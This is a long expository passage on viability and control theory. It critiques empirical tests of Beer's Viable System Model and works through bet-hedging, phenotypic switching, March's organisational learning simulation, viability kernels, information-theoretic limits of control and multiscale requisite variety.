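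System 3 is the exception. Its coefficient is close to zero overall and significantly negative in small firms, so Schwaninger and Scheef rejected their hypothesis about it. They suggest that central management now works through teams and networks that their questions didn't cover. Another possible reason is that the score doesn't separate enough control from too much. Many of the questions ask how much the units report to head office, so the score keeps rising with control, but Beer thought that head office should interfere no more than the identity of the whole requires.

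They also tested balance, measured by the spread among a firm's five scores. Uneven firms should have had a worse culture, but the effect was small and not significant. This counts against a general claim that all five functions should be equally developed. It is little evidence about the balance between System 3 and System 4, because a firm strong in System 3 and weak in System 4 can have the same spread as one strong in System 5 and weak in System 1. The difference between the System 3 and System 4 scores would have been a better measure.

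The design has more serious weaknesses. The same person rated both the firm's management and its culture, so someone who was proud of the firm would probably have rated both highly. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge this. The two sets of questions also overlap. "Shared values" counts towards System 2, while "coherent" counts towards culture, and a firm that adapts its strategy scores for System 4 and will also seem "adaptive". When Schwaninger and Scheef tried three financial indicators instead, the results were inconclusive. They attribute this to the indicators reflecting past performance, but the functions may have had little effect on financial performance.

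Every firm in the sample was still in business, so the survey can't compare survivors with failures. It doesn't test whether the five functions are necessary and sufficient, either. If they are necessary, no firm should survive without one of them. Schwaninger and Scheef report 212 firms in which not a single function scored above 3 on the five-point scale, and these firms existed all the same. A low score doesn't mean that a function is absent, but then the survey has no way to identify a firm that lacks one. (The firms in this breakdown add up to 353, which is more than the number of complete questionnaires.)

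Schwaninger and Scheef nevertheless conclude that the results strongly corroborate the model. They cite two earlier dissertations with the same outcome. Crisan Tran found in 2006 that System 4 had a significant positive influence on the viability of start-ups, and Frost found in 2005 that the functions correlated strongly with how long knowledge-sharing groups at Siemens lasted. Frost's measure is closer to survival than culture is. Together, the three studies make it plausible that organisations with well-developed management functions tend to be healthier, which most other theories of management would also predict.

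### Objections and replies

Critics find the model too general, and it is hard to refute. Beer accepted that no one can prove a model and that the test is whether it could turn out false. His evidence was that he and others had mapped more and more systems onto it, including steel companies, health services and a honeybee colony, and that the pattern always held. But he also quoted Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar makes a good model of the brain, if all you care about is that both take up space and last through time. If a suitable mapping exists between any two systems, finding another is weak evidence for the model. An observer who looks for a System 4 in a weaving shed will find one, as Beer did in a boss with a good idea.

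He also had an answer for organisations that survive without one of the functions. He argued that an organisation's survival so far doesn't guarantee that it will continue to exist or that it works well, and that many hospitals and universities operate at the edge of viability. That is reasonable, but unless someone says how long such an organisation has left, its survival can never count against the model. Schwaninger and Scheef's claim that an irresponsible company's success will end sooner or later has a similar problem. A fair test would record which functions each firm in a group lacked, predict which firms would fail within ten years, and then check whether they did.

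Beer answered the complaint that Ashby's law is a tautology by saying that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong, and asked why managers keep acting as if the law were false. This is a good defence of the law, but it doesn't justify the five functions, because Ashby's proof concerns a table of moves and outcomes and doesn't divide the regulator into departments. Beer also admitted that the number five was arbitrary in the sense that another description of the system might have given a different number.

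Other critics object that Beer treated organisations as organisms. He denied that this was an analogy, arguing that he had reduced the brain and the firm to their formal structure and found the same structure in both, much as one law of gravity covers apples and cannonballs. He conceded that a liver, unlike an employee, can't resign, and that a society passes on what it has learned while an animal's genes do not. He thought that neither difference affected the model, which concerns the function an element performs and not who performs it. The gravity comparison is generous, though, because physicists can calculate how fast an apple will fall, and no one has used Beer's axioms to calculate when a firm will fail.

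The objection about power is harder to answer. Schwaninger and Scheef cite Werner Ulrich, who argued in 1983 that the model's cybernetic logic dominates people and creates inhuman conditions. They reply that such criticism is about values and not based on data. Defenders can also point out that the model gives units freedom, which higher levels may limit only as far as the identity of the whole requires. Beer added that people accept constraints when they take on a role, and can leave if the system oppresses them. But leaving is hard for a steelworker in a town with one steelworks, and the restriction on higher levels protects a unit only if its members have some say in defining the identity of the whole.

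Beer knew that this was disputed. He had been thinking of President Allende as Chile's System 5, but in 1972 Allende told him that System 5 was the people. Beer accepted that a system's purpose depends on the observer, and that a health service has as many purposes as there are interests involved. The model can expose such disagreements, but it has no procedure for settling them. During the strike of October 1972, the government treated the truck owners as a disturbance to the food supply. The truck owners could have drawn the same diagram with their own livelihoods as the essential variable and nationalisation as the disturbance, and the five functions would have given an observer no basis for choosing between the two diagrams.

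## Efficiency now against survival later (1973–2008)

Beer thought that firms failed because System 3 and System 4 were out of balance, but he had no way to calculate the right balance. Between 1973 and 2008, ecologists, biologists and an organisation theorist worked out parts of that calculation for much simpler cases, such as cells with two states and simulated companies in a world of only 30 facts.

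### Steadiness and persistence

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, separated two properties that ecologists had usually treated as one. He called a system stable if it returns quickly to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with little fluctuation, and resilient if it can absorb large changes and still persist with the same relationships between its populations.

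The spruce budworm, a forest insect of eastern Canada, belongs to a community with low stability and high resilience. It is very rare most of the time, but there had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. An outbreak needs a run of dry years and plenty of mature balsam fir, most of which it kills. Spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, then recover, while young fir grow into food for the next outbreak. Populations swing enormously, but all the species have survived for three centuries.

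The trout of Lake Michigan looked much steadier. Fishermen caught around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, and a little more for the next four years. By the 1950s the trout were almost extinct. The sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes after entering through a canal, probably triggered the collapse. There were few lampreys at the time, but the fishermen were probably already taking as much as the stock could stand. Holling argued that decades of fishing had used up the population's resilience without any sign in the catch. He had no unfished lake for comparison, though, and he admitted that his examples were a biased sample.

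Holling pictured the difference between stability and resilience with a ball rolling in a bowl that has a slice cut out of its rim. Stability depends on how quickly the ball settles at the bottom. Resilience depends on how far it can roll and still come back, and on how high the lowest point of the rim is. People who manage a fishery for the largest steady catch focus on stability and may be reducing resilience. Holling advised them to keep options open and expect surprises. He didn't work out how many options to keep or how much to give up for them.

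### The arithmetic of a bad year

The growth given up to keep an option open is easy to calculate for an annual plant. Suppose each year brings season A with probability 0.8 or season B with probability 0.2, regardless of the year before. One type of plant suits A, and another suits B. Each type doubles its numbers in its own season and falls to 1% of them in the other. A third type, a generalist, multiplies its numbers by 1.2 in either season.

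Numbers multiply from year to year, so the long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

growth = 0.8 log₂(factor in A) + 0.2 log₂(factor in B).

For the A specialist this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6.64) ≈ −0.53 bits a year, where one bit means a doubling. The last column below shows how many plants an initial 1,000 become after eight A seasons and two B seasons, in any order.

| | Factor in A | Factor in B | Mean factor | Growth (bits a year) | After ten years |
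|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 2 | 0.01 | 1.60 | −0.53 | 26 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 6,192 |
| 80:20 mix of specialists | 1.602 | 0.408 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 7,221 |
| Perfect forecast | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1,024,000 |

The A specialist has the highest mean factor of the three strategies that work without a forecast, and it is the only one that dies out. Averaged over all possible histories, its population grows 111-fold in ten years. Nearly all of that average comes from the one history in nine in which season B never occurs. In the others, each B season cancels more than six doublings.

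Biologists call the 80:20 mix bet-hedging: a lineage gives up some growth in ordinary years to avoid ruin in bad ones. It works only if the mix re-forms every year, for example because every plant produces 80% A seeds and 20% B seeds whatever its own type. Two separate lines that each bred true would both die out. Like the baker, a lineage can also prepare too little or too much. A 95:5 mix prepares too little; it does better than the 80:20 mix in four years out of five, but in the long run it grows by only 0.10 bits a year. A 50:50 mix prepares too much and hardly grows at all.

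The mix only narrowly outperforms the generalist. A generalist that managed 1.22 instead of 1.2 would beat it without ever losing more than half its numbers in one year. *Pareto-optimal trade-off for phenotypic switching of populations in a stochastic environment* (2022) treats average growth and its variance as two separate goals and finds the best available trade-offs between them. The steadier option may be reasonable for a small population, since three B seasons in a row would cut the mix to 7% of its former size.

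A plant that always knew the coming season could produce only the right seeds and grow by 1 bit a year. The forecast is therefore worth about 0.71 bits a year to a plant that would otherwise use the mix. That is very close to the entropy of the season, 0.72 bits, and the reason is easiest to see if the wrong type dies out completely. The mix then multiplies by 2 × 0.8 in season A and 2 × 0.2 in season B, so

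growth = 0.8 log₂(2 × 0.8) + 0.2 log₂(2 × 0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

The 1 is the growth under a perfect forecast, and the 0.72 is the entropy. In the original example, the forecast is worth slightly less because 1% of the wrong plants survive.

### Paying for a sensor

Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler, of Rockefeller University, published a more general version of this calculation in 2005. In their model, cells grow continuously, and each environment lasts for a while before another replaces it. Cells can sense the new environment and switch to the state that suits it, which requires building and running a sensor all the time. Or they can switch at random, without sensing anything, so that a few cells are always in a state that doesn't suit the current environment but may suit the next.

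Random switching loses growth in two ways. Some cells keep moving into the slower state, and after each change the population takes time to recover from having too few cells of the right kind. With two environments that each last τ hours on average, a difference Δ between the fast and slow growth rates, and a switching rate H, the loss per hour is approximately

H + (1/τ) ln(1 + Δ/(2H)).

Suppose cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour in the right state and not at all in the wrong one. These are the losses for a cell line that switches at a rate of 5% an hour and for one that switches at 0.5%:

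| | Environment lasts 20 hours | Environment lasts 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast switcher (H = 0.05) | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Slow switcher (H = 0.005) | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Each line does better in the environment that changes at about the rate the line switches. Kussell and Leibler showed that this holds generally. The best rate of switching from one state to another is the probability that the environment suited to the first state is followed by the one suited to the second, divided by the average duration of the first environment. A lineage with the wrong rates behaves as if it had false information about its surroundings, and it grows more slowly as a result.

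A sensor is worth having if it uses up less growth than it saves. If a sensing cell takes an hour on average to respond to a change, the sensor can use up to roughly 0.13 of the cell's hourly growth when environments last 20 hours, but only about 0.025 when they last 200. When changes are rare, a population does better to go without sensors and keep a few cells that are poorly suited to the current environment but ready for another. Sensors are more valuable when the next environment is harder to predict. With four environments, any of the other three equally likely to follow, the limit at 20 hours rises from 0.13 to about 0.19.

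A cell that switches states at random regulates no better than the die-rolling player in Ashby's table game, and many such cells end up in the wrong state. The population survives without a sensor because natural selection favors the cells in the right state, which multiply and replace the others.

The calculation assumes a large population and environments that last long enough for the mix of cells to settle after each change. The reserve of slower cells can be as small as one in a million, in which case a colony of 10,000 would usually contain none. A single firm is even worse off because no luckier copy can replace it, so it can hedge only by dividing its own money and staff.

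### Two strains of yeast

In 2008, Murat Acar, Jerome Mettetal and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested the effect of switching speed in yeast. In their yeast, the GAL genes, which let cells digest the sugar galactose, form a switch with two settings. Genetically identical cells can be in either setting, and they occasionally flip at random. The experimenters engineered one strain that flipped often and another that flipped rarely, and grew both in two environments that alternated at different speeds.

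The fast switchers did better when the environments alternated quickly, and the slow switchers when conditions were more stable. *Stochastic Phenotype Switching to Counteract Fluctuations in the Environment* (2008), a summary of the work, adds that a mathematical model gave the same result and infers that switching rates can evolve to match the environment.

The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Because the strains had their switching speeds from the start, it shows which speed wins, but not that evolution would find it. *Adaptive Potential of Epigenetic Switching During Adaptation to Fluctuating Environments* describes a later experiment in which yeast could also mutate. It used a gene, URA3, that cells could switch on or off without changing their DNA. Cells needed the gene on when the medium lacked uracil, and off when the medium contained a drug that the gene's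 product turns into a poison. Mutation was the main route of adaptation however fast the medium alternated, although switching mattered under some conditions.

A mixture of states also does not prove that a population is hedging. In a medium with both glucose and galactose, yeast cells can benefit just from being in the rarer state, which would produce a mixture even if the environment never changed.

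### A company that learns too fast

When people in an organisation who hold different views talk to one another, they can destroy the variety that a changing environment calls for. March (1991) simulated this process in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploitation, in his terms, means refining what the organisation already does, much like internal optimisation. Exploration means searching and experimenting, which provide the new means that environmental adaptation needs.

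Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members each start with a random belief about every fact: +1, −1 or 0, for no opinion. The organisation also has a code, its official view, which starts at 0 throughout. In every period two things happen:

1. Where the code has a view and a member disagrees with it, the member adopts the code's view with probability p₁. This is the speed of socialisation.
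2. March picks out the members who are right about more facts than the code. Where most of them disagree with the code, it changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't. With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, for example, that is 87.5%.

Nobody in this system observes reality directly. Members learn only from the code, and the code changes only in response to members who know more. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* stresses the implication that members can learn together although none could learn alone.

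March ran each setting 80 times. The members and the code always ended up agreeing about everything, but they were sometimes wrong. The final level of knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt it. Fast learners are better informed at first, because the code is usually more accurate than they are, but the code can improve only while somebody disagrees with it. If one member is right about a fact that the code has wrong, the chance that this member still holds the correct view after five periods is 59% (0.9⁵) when p₁ is 0.1, and one in 100,000 when p₁ is 0.9.

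A company with some fast and some slow learners did better than one in which everybody learned at the same average speed. Early on, most of the gains came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones. So nobody has a personal reason to be slow, and a company that lets individuals set their own pace will probably have too few slow learners.

March then made reality change over time, giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. The code's knowledge rose to a moderate level and then fell until it was no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, no one held a different belief that could correct the code when a fact changed. But when each member also had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level indefinitely. The average recruit knew less than the person who had left, but a few happened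 to be right where the code had become wrong.

Where members were slow to adopt the code, turnover only lowered the code's knowledge, because people left before the organisation could use what they knew. Turnover would also help much less if the company hired people who already agreed with it.

March's procedure always identifies the members who know more than the code, even just after a fact has changed. This is harder in a real company, where a bakery's owner has to work out which of her dissenting managers is right, perhaps before the takings show it. The simulation also measures success by final knowledge, which favours slow learning, but that knowledge is of little use if the station closes before the company reaches it. When conditions change very fast, exploring may be worth less, because what the company learns is soon out of date.

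Separately from his simulation, March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation because its rewards are quicker, surer and closer to the people who do the work. Each success makes those people better at the present method, so an untried method looks worse by comparison. An owner who compares this month's returns on the new oven and the delivery round will nearly always choose the oven.

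### A forest designed for the usual fires

Turnover keeps spare variety in an organisation. A designer who knows which disturbances to expect has a reason to leave out spare variety and put every resource where trouble is most likely. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) examined what happens to such a design when the disturbances change.

Carlson and Doyle's model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding a tree. If a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If trees grow at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a point, after which most trees belong to one huge cluster and burn together. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield, for sparks that fell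 mostly in one corner, and the yield rose above 0.9. The empty sites formed firebreaks, which were closer together where sparks were more common.

A single row of 99 trees shows the weakness of such a design. Suppose 90% of sparks hit the first nine trees, the rest are spread evenly over the other 90, and the owner can build only five narrow firebreaks. The best arrangement has three blocks of three trees at the dangerous end and three blocks of 30 elsewhere. An average fire then burns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 trees, against about 16.5 if the firebreaks are evenly spaced. If sparks begin to fall evenly along the row, the tuned design loses 27.5 trees per fire, while the evenly spaced one still loses about 16.5. A small flaw can also raise losses sharply. If one tree bridges the gap between the dangerous end and the rest, the expected loss under the original spark pattern rises from 5.7 to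 14.8 trees.

Carlson and Doyle found that, on their grid, large fires became more common than small ones when sparks fell evenly on a forest designed for concentrated sparks. A gap in a firebreak also let the fire through, whereas small changes made no difference to a forest planted at random. They used the term "highly optimised tolerance" for this combination of high performance under the disturbances a designer expected and extreme sensitivity to flaws and unexpected disturbances.

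As a remedy, they describe giving up some of the peak yield for protection against flaws or several sparks at once. How much to give up depends on how likely those are, which the designer can't work out from the original spark distribution. They also warn that the model doesn't realistically represent any particular system, including forests. They compare it with power grids and computer networks, which survive most faults but sometimes fail massively after a trivial one. These comparisons are suggestive but don't test the model.

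### When specialising is right

Flexibility is not an advantage in itself. Thattai and van Oudenaarden (2004) point out in *Stochastic gene expression in fluctuating environments* that in an environment that never changes, a population grows fastest when every cell is of the fastest-growing type. The harder cases are environments that change rarely or only a little.

In the plant example, specialising is easier to justify when bad years are mild than when they are rare. If the wrong season only halved a type's numbers, a pure A population would grow by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 bits a year, and no mix would do better, even with season B coming one year in five. With the original factor of 0.01, replacing 1% of the A plants with B plants reduces numbers by about 1% after an A season but triples the survivors after a B season. A pure A population is then best only if B comes less than about once in 200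 years. For a grower who can't mix types, the specialist does better than the generalist if B comes in fewer than about 10% of years.

Here the best share of B plants shrinks smoothly to zero as the B season becomes rarer. For populations that switch at random, the best strategy can change abruptly. *Exact results for the evolution of stochastic switching* (2010) derives the conditions under which never switching is best, and shows that at the boundary of these conditions a slight change in the environment can shift the best strategy from no hedging to a good deal of it.

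A reliable forecast that takes few resources to make also favours specialising, provided the system can change over in time. A plant that can predict each year's season produces only the type of seed suited to that season. Forecasting and maintaining a range of responses both cost money, however. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (Garcia, Deslatte and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 American urban water utilities using records from 1990 to 2024. The types of organisation able to handle more complex water systems invested in both information processing and a range of responses, and were more efficient when the two were balanced. Because the study covers only 16 utilities, which the researchers sorted into types by judgement, the pattern does not prove a cause.

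Competition can also change whether more uniform performance helps a firm. March calculated the chance that a firm comes first among rivals whose performance varies at random. Against one rival, a higher average always helps. Against many, the winner is likely to be a firm that had an exceptionally good result, so refinements that raise average performance but make it more uniform can lower a firm's chance of winning. A firm that only has to avoid coming last benefits from more uniform performance.

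All these thresholds depend on knowing how often the bad season comes, and a system that has done well for a long time has little evidence about it. Suppose a grower sees 50 years without a season B. The chance of such a run is 61% if B comes once in 100 years, when some hedging is worthwhile, and 85% if it comes once in 300 years, when no hedging is, so the record barely distinguishes the two cases. Keeping 1% of B plants in the meantime reduces the grower's numbers after each good year by about 1%.

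## How many bits it takes to keep a system within limits (1991–2022)

Every round of Ashby's table games starts afresh, so a response that gives a good outcome now can't cause a bad one later. But the present state of a moving vehicle or a firm in debt restricts what it can do next. From the 1990s on, mathematicians, engineers and physicists extended Ashby's ideas to such systems and calculated how much information a controller needs to keep them within limits.

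### Within the limits and already lost

Suppose a vehicle must stay at or below position 10. It is at position 6, moving forward at speed 3, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 unit per second. At speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, which here is 4.5 units, but it has only 4. Even if the driver brakes at once, the vehicle will pass position 10 two seconds later at speed 1. No action can keep it within the limit, even though it is within the limit now.

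The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out a general theory of such cases in *Viability Theory* (1991). Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits for ever. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) puts the condition in terms of steps: at every step, the controller must be able to choose an action that keeps the system in the acceptable set. For the vehicle moving forward, the kernel consists of all states with

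position + v²/2 ≤ 10.

At position 6 the highest safe speed is √8, or about 2.83. At speed 3 the last safe position is 5.5.

Ashby had placed the trigger for a change of settings well inside the lethal limit. The kernel determines how far inside it has to be. The driver must brake 4.5 units before the limit at speed 3 but only half a unit before it at speed 1, so an alarm based on position alone will be either too late for a fast vehicle or needlessly early for a slow one.

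*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how a computer can find the kernel by elimination. In a simplified example, a vehicle moves in whole steps. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the vehicle then moves forward by the new speed. The computer starts with every state within the limits, and on each pass it removes the states from which every action leads outside the remaining set. The first pass removes position 10 at speed 2, because even braking to speed 1 takes the vehicle to 11, which is outside the limits. Position 8 at speed 3 survives that pass because braking leads to position 10 at speed 2, but the second pass removes it because that state is no longer in the set. The third pass removes position 5 at speed 4, since braking leads only to position 8 at speed 3. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are the kernel.

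If no states remain, failure is certain and the controller can only delay it. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* shows that in that case, if the acceptable set is closed and bounded, some starting states have the longest possible "life expectation". For example, a vehicle that can't go slower than speed 1 can stay on a road from 0 to 10 for at most ten seconds.

Well inside the kernel, the controller can pursue performance without endangering survival, but at the edge it can take only actions that keep the system inside. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses this to plan paths for racing cars, which have to drive fast without entering a bend they can't recover from.

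All this assumes that the controller knows how the vehicle responds. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by requiring a safe action whatever happens within a stated range. If a wet road may reduce the braking from 1 to 0.8, a vehicle at speed 3 may need 9/1.6 ≈ 5.6 units to stop, so the last safe position moves back from 5.5 to about 4.4. On ice that cuts the braking to 0.2, the vehicle needs 22.5 units, so a kernel calculated without ice in the range would include positions from which the vehicle could not stop in time on ice.

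The computation needed to find the kernel also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, there are 10,000 states to check for two variables, 100 million for four, and a trillion for six. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) put the practical limit for direct methods at about four variables. It focused on systems that engineers can split into subsystems, combining the separate results into a cautious estimate for the whole, much as Ashby had argued for partly separate parts. A grid can also introduce dangerous errors. If a computer rounds position 5.7 down to 5.5, it will classify the vehicle at speed 3 as safe when it has only 4.3 units left. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard methods can make this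 kind of mistake, and presents a method whose errors are always on the safe side.

### What a controller gains by looking

The existence of a safe action doesn't mean that the controller knows enough to choose it. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much a controller gains from observing the system. They measured uncertainty about the system's state by its entropy, H, and compared open-loop control, which acts without looking, with closed-loop control, which uses a measurement. Their bound is

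ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit of information about the system therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without observing the system.

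In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, neither action helps a blind controller, because the uncertainty stays at one bit. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0. The controller then uses one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, it gets 0.53 bits of information, and the system ends at 0 nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A controller with a third action, "set to 0", needs no information about the state.

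The bound holds because a measurement reduces the average uncertainty by I(X; C) bits, and the fixed action the controller then takes for each reading can't remove more uncertainty than the best blind action would. Someone who doesn't know the readings is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so the bound also holds for them.

The blind term must be the largest entropy reduction that a blind action could achieve from any starting distribution. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. Action A moves the ball to box 1 if it is in box 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Action B moves the ball to box 1 if it is in box 3 or 4, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Used blind, either action reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. But one bit of information, about which pair of boxes the ball is in, lets the controller put it in box 1 every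 time. That removes 2 bits, more than the 0.5 + 1 the formula would allow if the blind term were calculated only from the actual starting distribution. If the ball were known to be in box 1 or 2, action A alone would remove a full bit, so the correct limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

Ashby's entropy proof of 1956 already contains a special case of Touchette and Lloyd's bound, since his terms H(R) − H(R|D) are the mutual information between response and disturbance. His condition that no outcome repeats in a column means that blind action removes no uncertainty. Their bound also covers actions that reduce uncertainty by themselves, such as "set to 0", and actions that increase it.

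A controller that measures repeatedly benefits only from the new information in each measurement. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) proves that correlations between measurements limit the total reduction in entropy, so reading the same thermometer twice in a second helps little more than reading it once.

Touchette and Lloyd call limiting entropy a prerequisite for control, but it is not sufficient, as the boiler that kept a room at a constant 35 °C showed. The controller also needs a correct model of what its actions do. If someone rewires the two-state system so that "leave alone" flips it and "flip" leaves it alone, the controller still removes the full bit of uncertainty, but the system ends at 1 every time. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, such as the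 squared distance from a target. With such a measure, the rewired system's error would at least register as a high cost, but the controller would still need a correct model to fix it.

### Keeping up with errors that grow

A broom balanced on a hand falls faster the further it leans. Small errors grow even without an outside disturbance, so the person holding it needs a steady supply of information to correct them. Data-rate theorems give the minimum rate at which that information must arrive. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published important versions in 2004.

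Take a quantity whose deviation from its target doubles at every step, and to which each step adds an unpredictable disturbance somewhere in a range of width W. A sensor measures the deviation exactly but can send the controller only a limited number of different messages per step. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies in a range of width L. With m messages, the sensor can tell it which of m equal parts of the range the deviation is in. The controller corrects for the middle of that part, the remaining uncertainty doubles, and the new disturbance adds W:

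new L = 2L/m + W.

One bit allows two messages, so the uncertainty L becomes L + W at each step and grows without limit. Two bits allow four messages, so L becomes L/2 + W, which settles at 2W. At that width, each of the four parts is W/2 wide. Doubling widens the chosen part to W, and the disturbance adds another W, which brings the total back to 2W.

| Messages per step | Bits per step | Width in the long run |
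|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | More than doubles each step |
| 2 | 1 | Grows by W each step |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3W |
| 4 | 2 | 2W |
| 8 | 3 | 1.33W |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.002W |

The first bit only offsets the doubling. Additional bits narrow the range by rapidly shrinking amounts, but no number of bits can bring the width below W, because each disturbance arrives after the message. A system whose limits are 10W apart needs three possible messages per step, and one whose limits are 1.5W apart needs at least six. The average number of bits per step also matters, so a channel that alternates between one bit and two holds the width between 3W and 4W.

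For several quantities, the controller needs more than

log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

bits per step, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the factors by which the growing errors multiply (in the language of linear systems, the sizes of the unstable eigenvalues). If one error doubles, another grows by half and a third shrinks by half, the minimum is 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits. The shrinking error adds nothing to the requirement, for the same reason that a large body of water helps a thermostat.

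The data-rate theorem adds to Ashby's law that a system can need information even when nothing disturbs it. The minimum rate depends on how fast the system amplifies its own errors. The size of the disturbances affects how narrow a range the controller can maintain, but not the minimum rate needed to maintain any range. The information must also keep arriving. If a system receiving two bits per step misses one message, its range grows from 2W to 5W. If the system can survive that, the range shrinks to 3.5W and then 2.75W once the messages resume.

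*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes topological feedback entropy, a measure that links these rates to viability. It is the smallest average information rate above which a controller can keep the state inside a controlled invariant set, meaning a set that the state never has to leave if the controller acts suitably. The viability kernel is the largest such set within the limits. For linear systems, keeping the state near a point and keeping it inside a set lead to the same kind of formula, but for nonlinear systems they are fundamentally different problems.

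Calculating 2W requires knowing the growth factor and the width of the disturbances in advance. If the errors begin to grow fivefold at each step, two bits give a new width of 1.25L + W, so the width grows without limit even if the controller learns of the change immediately. If the disturbances have no maximum size, no finite range is certain to contain the errors, and versions of the theorem for that case limit the average squared error instead. That average can be acceptable even if the system occasionally leaves the range it must stay within to survive.

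### Many small responses and one large shock

These bit counts treat the regulator as a single unit, but many regulators have parts that may or may not act together. A thousand ants, each free to go left or right, have 1,000 bits of variety, but they will fail to drag a heavy twig home if each chooses independently. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argued that Ashby's law needed a version that distinguishes large-scale disturbances from small ones. A large change calls for a response on a similar scale, whereas a roof doesn't have to respond to each raindrop.

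Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) supplied such a law in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. They treat a system as a set of components, each paired with the part of the environment it has to respond to. The system matches its environment only if every component has a different state for each condition that requires a different response from it. For example, two thermostats in separate rooms must be able to act independently if the rooms get cold at different times, but their behaviour must be correlated if the rooms always need heating together.

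To measure variety at each scale, they divide the system into more and more parts. Let S(n) be the sum of the entropies of n parts, each taken separately. The complexity at scale n is then

C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1), with S(0) = 0.

C(1) is the entropy of the whole system. At larger scales, C(n) is the information shared by the two parts that the latest division has separated. Here are the values for teams of four ants, each of which goes left or right with equal probability:

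| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two pairs that move together | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All move together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The multi-scale law of requisite variety requires a system to be at least as complex as its environment at every scale. Suppose a twig has to go left or right and moves only if all four ants pull the same way. This environment has a profile of 1, 1, 1, 1. The independent ants have more than enough variety at scale 1 but fail because they have none at scale 2. The pairs fail because they have none at scale 3. Four crumbs that have to go in unrelated directions have a profile of 4, 0, 0, 0. The ants that always move together fail in this environment because they have one bit at scale 1 instead of four.

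If the state of each of two components determines what its part of the environment requires, the components must share at least as much information as the two requirements do. The proof uses this fact to compare two groups at each step of the division.

The totals in the table are equal because the sum over all scales always equals the sum of the components' separate entropies. A team can therefore gain coordination only by giving up independence, unless its members acquire more possible behaviours. This defines part of Beer's problem about the freedom of units more exactly. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use public policy as an example. A single national education policy can't suit towns with different needs, and towns that each set their own trade policy can't deal effectively with a corporation that operates in all of them.

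The law doesn't require a central controller. Two unconnected thermostats will act together if the same cold weather reaches both rooms. The ants might also act together if they could all smell the nest.

The profile depends on how the observer divides the system. If the first division puts each pair of ants in its own half, the profile for the pairs becomes 2, 0, 1, 1. The law holds for any method of division if the observer divides the environment the same way, so a single failure at any scale proves a mismatch. A system that passes at every scale may still give the wrong responses, as with Ashby's original law.

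The more serious limitation is that the calculation starts from the probabilities of the system's states in a particular environment. It can show that the ants, behaving as they do now, won't move the twig, but not whether they would start pulling together if a twig appeared. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call their formalism purely descriptive and leave adaptation to future work. When a system has to switch between many small problems and an occasional large one, the time this takes may matter more than either profile.

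### Which information matters for survival

The nerve of Ashby's insect could carry 2,000 bits a second, but all of them may have been about leaves and of no use for survival. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed identifying useful information by scrambling the information and seeing whether the system's chances of survival fall. The drop is the information's viability value. The previous section measured a forecast's value by a population's growth, but this measure is based on a system's continued existence, so the system doesn't need to reproduce.

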